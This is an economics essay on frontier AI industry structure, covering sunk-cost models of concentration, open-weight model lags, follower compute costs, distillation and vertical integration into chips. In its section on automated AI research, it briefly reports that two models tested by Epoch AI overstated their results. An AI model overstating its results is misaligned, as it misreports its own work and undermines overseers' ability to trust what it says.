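The result is different if buyers value capability in proportion to K, so that each 10 points add the same number of dollars to the price. Quality is then ln(fC/S₀), where S₀ is the training compute at which a model is worth nothing, and the best share f solves (1 − f)/f = ln(fC/S₀).

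| Total compute as a multiple of S₀ | Best share for training |
|---|---|
| 10 | 41% |
| 100 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 12% |

In this case a growing company should gradually shift its compute towards serving customers. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025, which does not fit that pattern, although it was also spending ahead of its revenue.

If compute is scarce, Amodei's stylised firm has a θ of 1. If it can buy all the compute it wants but has a limited number of customers, θ is 0.5, because the $50 billion it spends on training is half of the $100 billion left after serving costs.

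When customers are the limit, θ also determines whether a firm meets Amodei's condition for profit, that the share of compute spent on training must stay below the gross margin. For each dollar of sales, a firm with gross margin m spends 1 − m on serving and, if it sets its training budget optimally, θm on training. Training's share of the total is θm/(θm + 1 − m), which is below m exactly when θ is below 1.

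### Why some industries stay concentrated

These calculations leave out rivals. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, John Sutton (1991) studied how an industry's structure changes as its market grows, using twenty food and drink markets in six countries. His explanation is based on sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover by leaving the market.

Some sunk costs depend only on technology or law, such as the cost of the smallest efficient factory or of a licence. Economists call these exogenous. Duvall and Ford (2001), in *Changing Industry Structure*, describe what happens in such an industry as a game with two stages. Firms first decide whether to enter and pay a sunk cost σ, then compete for customers. Suppose customers spend a fixed total M and the N firms that enter choose quantities, as in Cournot's model. Each firm then earns M/N² before its entry cost, and firms keep entering until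 that equals σ:

N = √(M/σ)

Three of Amodei's firms have combined sales of $450 billion. If each firm must spend $50 billion to enter, the formula gives three firms. If the market quadrupled and the cost of entry stayed the same, the formula would give six.

Tougher price competition leaves room for fewer firms. If firms with identical products would undercut each other down to cost, a second firm that foresees this will not enter, because it could never recover σ.

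Other sunk costs are endogenous, meaning that firms choose how much to spend to beat their rivals. *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019) gives advertising and research as the main examples, along with media companies' competition for talent and premium content. A bigger market makes leadership worth more, so every firm spends more to win it. The extra spending uses up revenue that would otherwise have supported more firms, so a few large firms can keep most of the market however much it grows.

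The sunk part of a lab's budget is mostly its training runs, experiments and salaries. Chips are less of a sunk cost because their owner can reuse or sell them.

### Sutton's example

Sutton's main example adds a stage to the game, as Arvas (2014), in *İçsel Batık Maliyetler ve Piyasa Yapısı*, explains in Turkish. Firms pay to enter, choose the quality of their product, and then compete on quantity. Customers buy whichever product has the highest ratio of quality to price. A product of quality u costs

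F(u) = σ + (h/γ)(u^γ − 1)

where h sets the price of the first improvements and γ sets how quickly further improvements become expensive. Once a firm is spending far more than the entry cost, raising quality by 1 per cent raises its outlay by about γ per cent.

A firm that raises its quality 1 per cent above its rivals' increases its profit before fixed costs by 2(N − 1)²/N per cent. Since entry continues until those profits only just cover fixed costs, the two percentages must be equal, and in a large market

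N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2

The number of firms in this equation does not depend on the size of the market. A γ of 2 gives 2.6 firms, 4 gives 3.7 and 10 gives 6.9, which round down to 2, 3 and 6 surviving firms. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) uses a version of Sutton's equation that reduces to the same formula when the market is large.

Ford and Stern also asked whether customers lose from this kind of concentration. In their numerical case, γ is 2 and firms begin to spend on quality once the market reaches about 1,000 units. The market then has room for 3.2 firms, and this number slowly falls towards 2.6 as the market grows. When the market is ten times larger, the formulas give a price about 10 per cent higher and a quality about three times as high, so customers are better off despite having fewer suppliers.

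### How many AI firms this allows

If the amount buyers will pay for a model grows as S^θ, where S is spending, then the cost of a model of quality u grows as u^(1/θ), so Sutton's γ, the exponent in that cost, is 1/θ. A low θ makes quality expensive to raise, which discourages firms from trying to outspend each other and leaves room for more of them.

The formula also covers the case where value is linear in capability. Quality is then the logarithm of spending, and γ equals ln(F/F₀), where F is each firm's spending and F₀ is the spending that produces a worthless model. Because γ now rises without limit, the number of firms grows with the market, though slowly. There is room for about 4 firms when each spends 100 times F₀, about 5 at 1,000 times and nearly 9 at a million times. The industry therefore becomes less consolidated as the market grows if returns are logarithmic in dollars as well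 as in capability.

Polo presents a simpler model by the economist Richard Schmalensee, in which prices are fixed and firms compete only by spending. Suppose the market share of a firm that spends S is S^θ divided by the total of S^θ for all firms. As the market grows, the number of firms approaches θ/(θ − 1) if θ is above 1 and grows without limit if θ is 1 or less.

| θ | 10 points multiply what buyers will pay by | Firms in Sutton's model | Firms in Schmalensee's model |
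|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | No limit |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 3.7 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 32 | Fewer than 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 100 | Fewer than 2 | 2 |

Both models allow Amodei's "three, maybe four" firms, but at θ of about 0.22 to 0.38 in Sutton's and 1.33 to 1.5 in Schmalensee's. Customers switch more easily in Sutton's model. With three firms, a 1 per cent lead in quality raises a firm's profit before fixed costs by 2.7 per cent in Sutton's model and by 0.7 per cent in Schmalensee's. Software developers who change AI models every few weeks resemble Sutton's customers, while a bank with a long contract and staff trained on one product is closer to Schmalensee's.

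All of this assumes that identical firms choose their spending once and simultaneously. Real labs replace their models within months, and one lab's research makes its rivals' next models cheaper. Labs are also not identical if one has an advantage because its AI speeds up its own research. Polo describes work by economist Federico Etro in which a leader with such an advantage expands and some smaller firms leave, while the rest behave as before.

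Polo notes a related result by Avner Shaked and Sutton, in which only a few firms survive because better quality raises fixed costs but not the cost of each sale. Longer reasoning does not meet that condition, because it raises the cost of each answer.

### A monopolist deciding how much to train

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) describes a monopolist that chooses the size of its model, the amount of training text and the number of tokens to sell. Quality is the inverse of prediction error. Each customer has a minimum quality below which the model is useless to them, so a better model brings in more customers and raises the price the firm can charge. The highest possible price grows as quality to some power g, so it is proportional to quality when g is 1, but when g is 0 it grows only with the logarithm of quality.

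Hao and Merrill then compared the profit-maximising growth in spending with actual trends from Epoch AI. Training compute was growing fivefold a year, compute per dollar 1.37-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. In their model, spending should grow at most 4.1-fold a year if g is 0, so they concluded that labs were expanding too fast. Fivefold growth would be justified only if g were about 0.77, meaning that customers' willingness to pay barely diminishes as quality rises.

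However, their limit applies to growth in dollars spent, while the fivefold figure measures growth in FLOP. Each dollar bought 1.37 times as much compute every year, so spending was growing only about 3.7-fold, which is within the limit even when g is 0. In the formula they used for other values of g, the break-even falls from 0.77 to about 0.62. The limits are also loose, and the two formulas give different results where they should give the same one, so the comparison cannot establish whether labs spend too much.

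Their warnings about the future are sounder. If chips stopped improving, increasing compute fivefold would require spending five times as much, which is more than the model allows at any g up to 1. If the supply of text ran out, the best size for an AI model would stay fixed, and cheaper chips would reduce the amount worth spending.

In this model, quality grows as roughly the 0.15 power of training cost, and profit before training costs grows as the square of the highest price, so θ is about 0.3g, or at most 0.3. Because methods improve, the monopolist's budget can still grow severalfold a year, as Altman's conclusion requires. Hao and Merrill thought his phrase about super-exponential value was not well defined, but they agreed that exponential investment could be profitable while efficiency kept improving and data did not run short. They exclude competition, a g above 1 and AI that speeds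 up its own development, any of which could change the answer.

### Two developers, and the cost of a close rival

*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) examines whether AI growth would encourage investment in renewable energy. Its model compares how fast the value of capability rises with how fast the energy cost of capability rises, and θ is the ratio of the value exponent to the energy-cost exponent. When θ is 1 or more, a single developer either stays small or builds the best model possible, even if that means burning fossil fuel. When θ is below 1, the price of electricity limits the developer.

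Gui and Dai then added a second developer to their model. Both developers choose a capability and then set a price, and customers differ in how much they value quality. Gui and Dai solved the capability stage numerically. Competition reduced what each developer earned from extra capability. With low demand the market supported only one developer, and with very high demand both kept scaling on fossil power. In the settings based on the United States, both kept scaling this way only if the market was worth more than $170 billion.

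The price formulas show how much a close rival reduces the leader's revenue. The table gives each firm's revenue, before training costs, as a percentage of what the leader would earn alone.

| Follower's quality relative to the leader's | Leader's revenue | Follower's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 8% |
| 80% | 31% | 6% |
| 95% | 9% | 2% |

If quality is measured by what customers would pay, a rival model 80 per cent as good as the leader's can reduce the leader's revenue by more than two thirds. The follower earns most at a little over half the leader's quality, where the two firms sell to different kinds of customer, and earns less if it comes closer. A developer that depends on sales revenue should therefore stop well short of the frontier, but one that benefits in other ways, such as a cloud company or a government-backed lab, has less reason to stop.

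### What buyers have paid for better models

The price of the best models gives one estimate of θ. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If the test separates strong models from weak ones as sharply as the capability index's reference benchmark does, the two models are about 1.1 units apart on the index. Judging by Meta's Llama models, ten times the compute adds 0.28 to 0.46 units. A tenfold price for 1.1 units implies a θ of about 0.25 to 0.41.

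That range rests on a single test, which the seller of the cheaper model ran, and the prices partly reflect the two models' running costs. In Gui and Dai's model, the gap between the leader's and follower's prices is also twice what the difference in quality alone would justify. Correcting for that would lower θ to between 0.18 and 0.29.

The difference may be worth far more to customers than its price. Over 100 attempts each, Opus completes 20 more tasks than Ergo, and the extra cost equals the price of 900 Ergo attempts, or 45 for each extra task. If an Ergo attempt cost 10 cents, Opus would be worth buying whenever a finished task was worth more than $4.50, as most professional tasks are. But a customer who can recognise failures could try Ergo first and send only the 35 failed tasks to Opus. The total cost would be the price of 450 Ergo attempts instead of 1,000, and Anthropic would lose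 about two thirds of its sales to that customer.

Estimates of θ based on revenue growth are higher. In the graphs that Ord and West discussed, OpenAI's compute and revenue each roughly tripled every year. Taken alone, this suggests a θ of 1, but methods were also improving about threefold a year, so effective compute grew ninefold and θ would be about 0.5. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure nearly quadrupled in the year to the first half of 2026, while its third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier. Assuming the same improvement in methods, θ is about 1.

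Both figures are probably too high, because many new customers would have bought some AI even if the models had not improved, and because revenue also pays for compute, as Ord pointed out. Price wars push the estimate down, since prices then reflect only part of what a better model is worth, but they are unlikely to offset a twelvefold rise in sales.

Gui and Dai estimated the same ratio from regional data on AI investment, electricity use and scores on one benchmark. Their exponents imply a θ of about 1.4 for the United States, 1.3 for China and 0.8 for the European Union. Each value exponent comes from only three yearly observations, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the US exponent runs from −19 to 26. Investment also reflects what investors hope to earn. When Gui and Dai considered price-based estimates, China and the European Union changed places, but the United States stayed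 above 1.

| Evidence | θ |
|---|---|
| Hao and Merrill's monopolist | At most 0.3 |
| Price of Opus 5.5 against Ergo | 0.25 to 0.41 |
| OpenAI's revenue and compute | About 0.5 |
| Amodei's stylised firm | 0.5 to 1 |
| Anthropic's revenue and compute | About 1 |
| Gui and Dai, United States | 1.4 |

Price-based estimates are the most relevant to a firm deciding whether to outspend its rivals, because they come closest to measuring what customers pay for quality itself. They are well below 1. A θ of 0.25 to 0.41 allows two or three firms in Sutton's model and any number in Schmalensee's, so at these values the industry's structure depends mostly on how easily customers switch between firms.

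Altman's third observation requires θ to rise over time, and Anthropic's sales offer a rough test. Its revenue grew about tenfold in 2024 and nearly tenfold again in 2025, while the best models improved by similar amounts each year. Value therefore grew exponentially, by about the same factor for each equal step in capability. In the first seven months of 2026 revenue rose about sevenfold. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, those months brought as much progress as 14 months at the old pace, and revenue should have grown about 15-fold to match the old trend. Revenue slightly outpaced that trend only if progress ran at 1.3 times the old pace, the low end of METR's range. Sales are also an imperfect measure of value, because they depend partly on customers won from rivals and leave out what customers gain beyond what they pay.

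## How fast followers catch up, and at what cost

How long a leading lab can charge a premium depends on how soon a close substitute appears. In late 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three to seven months on most tests. At recent rates of progress, to stay six months behind, a lab needs between a tenth and a quarter of the leader's training compute. Followers with much less compute than that have stayed close partly by training on the leaders' outputs.

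### Measuring the lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that the research firm Artificial Analysis built to compare models over time. For each open-weight model, he counted how many days before its weights became public a publicly available closed model had first matched its score. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. These lags show no clear trend.

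The lag also grows by a day every day until the next open release. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. A lab's average lag is therefore its lag at release plus half the time between releases.

Epoch AI found that followers lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points, on its Capabilities Index in the first months of 2026, compared with three months and 7 points in its October 2025 estimate. The months and points do not quite agree, because the best models gain 14 points a year and would need about seven months to gain 8. A likely reason is that closed models improve in jumps. The count in months starts from the first release to pass a given score, even if that release passed it easily, so the lag looks shorter than it would on a smooth trend.

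Other researchers have applied the same idea to other tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index of cybersecurity tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short security tasks and a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, assessed general and cybersecurity skills. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from METR's time horizons, and the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

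| Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Artificial Analysis index (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | Best available, early 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Short security tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
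| General ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cybersecurity (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| METR's time horizons (Mozilla) | Best available | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | Best available | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | Best available | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks matters most to buyers. Developers can train a model to do well on public benchmark questions, and a follower under pressure to look competitive has more reason to do so. If private tests resemble real work more closely, customers who switch to an open model are further behind than public scores suggest.

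The measured lag can depend on the test, even for the same pair of models. Raschka's 71 days for Llama 3.1 are counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* averages four benchmarks, and on that measure the first open model to match GPT-4o was DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. It also found that, on tasks both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. But AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models released before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had seen. It did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

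### From a lag to a cost

Suppose the leader's training compute grows g-fold a year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability e-fold a year. The leader's model from t years ago used 1/gᵗ of the compute it uses now, and matching that model with today's methods takes only 1/eᵗ as much again. A follower t years behind therefore needs this share of the leader's current compute:

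1 / (g × e)ᵗ

If compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold each year, a follower six months behind the leader needs 1/√12, or 29 per cent, of the compute the leader uses now. Both firms buy chips at today's prices, so the follower also spends 29 per cent as much on compute.

The fourfold rate is now somewhat out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Spending on training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and the rest of the growth comes from chips, which do 49 per cent more work per dollar each year. The table uses fivefold growth and a range of estimates for efficiency.

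| Yearly gain in efficiency | Share needed, 3 months behind | Share needed, 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 51% | 26% |
| 4 times | 47% | 22% |
| 6 times | 43% | 18% |
| 10 times | 38% | 14% |
| 20 times | 32% | 10% |

Being three months behind the leader costs two to three times as much as being six months behind. The smaller gap may not be worth the extra money for a company whose customers accept a product that is nearly as good.

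These figures are for a follower that knows the leader's current methods. If it knew only the methods the leader used for the older model, it would need 67 per cent of the leader's compute at three months and 45 per cent at six. The figures also depend on the leader continuing to use more compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. With no growth in compute and a sixfold gain in efficiency, a follower six months behind would need 41 per cent. The formula also leaves out the cost of experiments.

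### How fast methods improve

The efficiency rate is the least certain number in the calculation. Ho and colleagues estimated it from c, the term for the quality of methods in their formula K = a ln F + c. Among the best models, c rose by 0.297 a year. With the average Llama slope of 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. (Here e is the base of natural logarithms, 2.718.)

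A small change in the slope changes the result a lot because the slope is in the exponent. The slope for the first Llama family gives an estimate of 5 times a year, while Llama 2's gives 4 and Llama 3.1's gives 20. With a flatter slope, the formula attributes less of the improvement to compute and more to methods. Including the error in the trend widens the range to between 1 and 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best methods instead of the highest scores, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

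*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates: the eight-month halving time that Goldstein and Salib cite, Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and a figure of about threefold based on the prices of open models. The newer Epoch AI essay gives a higher estimate of about tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 50. It also counts post-training, which most earlier estimates barely covered.

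The compute needed to match an old model may fall faster than any of these rates, because the follower can learn from the model itself. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that it falls by a factor of 60 a year. Models such as Grok, which used a lot of compute for their ability, may inflate that estimate, but the factor is still 16 to 26 a year at capability levels that exclude them.

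Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is a single example in which the compute needed for a given score fell about as fast as that. It scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as much. At the average Llama slope, closing the two-point gap would take perhaps 1.6 times the compute, which leaves a factor of about 7 in under half a year, or roughly 60 a year. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true factor could be much smaller. But even a tenfold yearly gain in methods would explain a factor of only about 3 over that period.

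*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better methods. More developers can afford a given capability (the "access effect"), and everyone gets more from the compute they already have (the "performance effect"). The firms with the most compute are therefore still likely to reach new capabilities first, and they can profit from them before others reach them.

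The leader may even gain more than its followers, because some methods work better at scale. In an experiment described in the Epoch AI essay, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds for the methods labs use now, the rate in the formula is lower for a lab with little compute. However, the experiment's runs were millions of times smaller than commercial ones.

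### Whether a tenfold gap in compute can close

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked whether such labs could compensate for having less compute. A new method narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one.

A lab with little compute could invent better methods than its rivals. DeepSeek has produced several influential ones. Scarcity pushes a lab to try risky ideas that save compute, and a failed idea costs it far less than it would cost a leader. But testing whether a method works at scale also takes compute, and the richest labs can hire the researchers they want. Ho points out that the transformer came from Google and reasoning models from OpenAI, and thinks the richer labs probably innovate faster.

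Copying methods is easier. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, academics came close to reproducing it with about half the compute. Their version scored 80 on a test where the original scored 90. Several labs released reasoning models within months of o1. Ho doubts that copying can overcome a tenfold gap. Even a lab that understood a new method immediately would spend perhaps three months on its own training run while the leader moved on. Leaders also copy from followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

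Distillation most clearly favours the poorer lab, because a weaker model has the most to learn from a stronger one. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of R1. The sizes in the table include only the parameters a model uses for each token.

| Model | Size | School mathematics contest (AIME) | Broader mathematics test (MATH) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
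| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Ho calculates that without distillation, the Qwen models would have needed several times as much pre-training compute to reach their scores on the science test, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. The smallest model scores 86 per cent as high as R1 on MATH but less than half as high on the science questions, where guessing among four answers would score 25 per cent. A buyer who looked only at MATH would badly overestimate the model's ability.

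Broader evidence suggests smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model trained using distillation and other techniques, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the large ones they were distilled from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini in only about 56 per cent of comparisons. Ho concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. A distilled model also tends to be worse at recalling facts than its teacher, and a lab still seems to need to do its own RL to train a model to work through long tasks.

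The lag formula allows a rough check on that conclusion. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency sixfold each year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute should trail by about eight months. If distillation cuts the compute it needs by a factor of three, the lag falls to just over four months, almost exactly the average that Epoch AI measured. The agreement proves little, because the factor of three is a guess based on Ho's estimate of "several times". Still, the measured lags are hard to explain if poorer labs rely only on published methods and their own research.

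### What could widen the gap

Followers have stayed close partly by renting chips. The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese labs could still use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

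If Moonshot were always about two months behind at release and released a model every six months, its average lag would be five months. With a year between releases, the average would be eight months. The true lags would probably be longer, because a lab with less compute would also be further behind on the day of release.

By early 2026, Ho thought the gap in compute between Chinese and American labs had not changed much, which would explain why the gap in capability had not either. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Ho did not expect the gap to narrow within two or three years, because American companies are building so many data centres and China is behind in making its own chips, though he thought Chinese chipmakers might catch up later. Access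 to hardware does not explain everything, since Amazon has no such trouble buying chips and Amazon's Ergo is still twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A leader can also withhold its best models, which prevents followers from distilling them. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Measured lags leave out unreleased models, so they understate the gap between the labs. Only released products affect current sales, however, and a lab that withholds a model gives up the revenue from it and needs another way to pay for the next one.

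Live feedback could also help closed labs. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says they could dominate RL on users' reactions, since developers of downloadable models see little of how people use them. It predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive automation, where a cheap model is good enough.

The largest potential advantage is AI that does AI research. A lab with a powerful internal model and plenty of chips could run many more automated researchers than its rivals. If the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic reflects methods improving 36-fold a year, a follower whose methods improved sixfold would fall behind by a factor of 6 in effective compute each year, or nearly 8 points on the worked example's scale, unless it could copy the new methods.

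In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested this kind of research by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the method. In a separate test, six models attempted 11 tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summed up the result in *The Epoch Brief* as "not yet".

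These results are consistent with METR's finding. Researchers at a lab can use models to write code and run experiments while choosing the direction themselves, which may speed up their work a great deal even if the models invent little alone. Whether this speedup compounds depends on how much extra research improves efficiency. If doubling all the research ever done more than doubles efficiency, each improvement in AI researchers produces a larger one, and the leader accelerates. Existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. The Epoch AI essay on efficiency gives a reason to doubt a runaway acceleration, which is that many methods help only in larger training runs, and even a brilliant AI researcher would still need those runs.

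Amodei thought automated research might instead remove every company's advantage, because the ability to build models could spread. He told Patel that this would commoditise the whole economy, not just AI, and that it was far in the future. Patel thought AI might be commoditised sooner than other industries, because research depends heavily on raw intelligence and new AI methods already spread unusually fast.

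For that to happen, the leaders would have to sell the models that do the research, or followers would have to build their own. Even with the same methods, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would stay 10 points behind.

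## Why the surviving firms may own chips, data centres and products

A lab can get more compute from the same budget if it stops paying its suppliers' profits. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, had a gross margin of 74.8 per cent in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its customers therefore paid about four times what its products cost to make. A firm can keep such a margin by taking over a stage of its own supply chain, which economists call vertical integration.

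Suppose chips make up 60 per cent of the cost of compute. A firm that got them at Nvidia's production cost would pay 45 per cent less for compute, so the same budget would buy 1.8 times as much. Because returns are logarithmic, the extra compute would add only 2.6 points on the worked example's scale.

The effect on profit is much larger. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic's compute costs rose to 58 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Cutting them by 45 per cent would add about $4.4 billion to its quarterly profit, more than enough to erase its operating loss. This is an upper limit, because Anthropic already uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, and designing chips costs money. Still, the estimate suggests that integration has more influence on which firms can afford to continue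 than on which has the best model.

### Two margins on one service

Suppose a chatbot subscription uses $20 of compute a month, and the number of subscribers, in millions, is 100 minus the monthly price in dollars. A company that owns both the compute and the model makes the most profit by charging $60, which gets it 40 million subscribers and earns it $40 a month on each.

If the compute belongs to a separate supplier, the supplier sets a price w and the lab then adds its own margin. The lab's best price is halfway between w and 100, so it sells (100 − w)/2 million subscriptions. The supplier's profit is

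(w − 20) × (100 − w) / 2

which is highest when w is $60. The lab then charges $80.

| | One owner | Separate supplier and lab |
|---|---|---|
| Price of compute to the lab | $20 | $60 |
| Price to subscribers | $60 | $80 |
| Subscribers | 40 million | 20 million |
| Supplier's monthly profit | – | $800 million |
| Lab's monthly profit | – | $400 million |
| Total monthly profit | $1.6 billion | $1.2 billion |

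The two separate firms charge more and earn less, because each ignores the profit the other loses when a higher price drives subscribers away. Economists call this double marginalisation. A third margin, such as a cloud company's between the chip designer and the lab, would cut subscribers to 10 million.

The example assumes that the supplier can meet all demand for compute, which was not true in 2026. *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team* (Wang, 2026) presents the company's move into chips as a response to a shortage of processors. If a shortage limited the service to 20 million subscribers, a single owner would charge $80 too, so integration would change who gets the profit without lowering the price.

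A firm that uses its own scarce chips also gives up the rent that other firms would pay for them. Google supplies its TPU chips to Anthropic, so every TPU it keeps for its Gemini models is one it could have rented out. Owning the chips therefore makes Google richer, but its training costs more than the chips' production cost suggests.

### Ordering capacity and reaching customers

A lab has to reserve data centres a year or two before it knows how many customers it will have, which is the forecasting problem Amodei described. In a note for investors, Peterson (2026) expected Anthropic's compute to grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. Nvidia faces the same forecasting problem with its own suppliers. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

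A company with several businesses can use spare chips in another business or rent them out. SpaceX, whose AI division competes with Anthropic, agreed to rent Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

Renting computing power from competitors also carries risks. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its plans from what it orders. All three have invested in Anthropic and use its models.

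A firm that owns a popular product can bring its model to customers who never chose that model. Korinek and Vipra noted that Google built its AI into Gmail and its document software, and Microsoft did the same with Office. This access to customers can matter more than a small lead in capability.

Nvidia is expanding from chips towards customers. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and is reportedly developing its own open models, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. Free models could pay for themselves by increasing demand for its chips.

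### What contracts can do instead

A contract can remove the second margin without a merger. In the example, the supplier could sell compute at its $20 cost and charge the lab a fixed $1 billion a month. The lab would then charge subscribers $60 and keep $600 million, so both firms would earn more than before. A contract that makes the lab pay for unused capacity has a similar effect once it is signed, because serving another customer adds nothing to the lab's compute bill until the capacity runs out. But the supplier's margin still affects how much capacity the lab reserves.

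Shareholdings can also align the two sides. *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment, describes an agreement in which Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud over ten years. Amazon, which had already invested $8 billion, invested another $5 billion immediately and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial targets. As a shareholder, Amazon would bear part of the loss if it treated Anthropic badly.

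Anthropic protects itself mainly by having many suppliers. Forlini reports that the company spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip from Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD. *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* (Hsiao, 2026) compares its purchasing to hedging and cites a $10 billion agreement with Volta Infra, a seven-month-old start-up.

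Contracts can still leave a lab exposed. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that Anthropic's $1.25 billion-a-month agreement with SpaceX runs to May 2029 but can end early. Suppliers are also becoming lenders. Broadcom, which helps other companies design chips, will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its own filing, warned of possible conflicts of interest.

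Anthropic's newest arrangement falls between renting and owning. Under Anthropic Direct, partners provide the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the compute for five years at a total of $125.2 billion before interest. The company expects this to be cheaper in the long run and to reduce its dependence on competitors.

### The fixed cost of a chip

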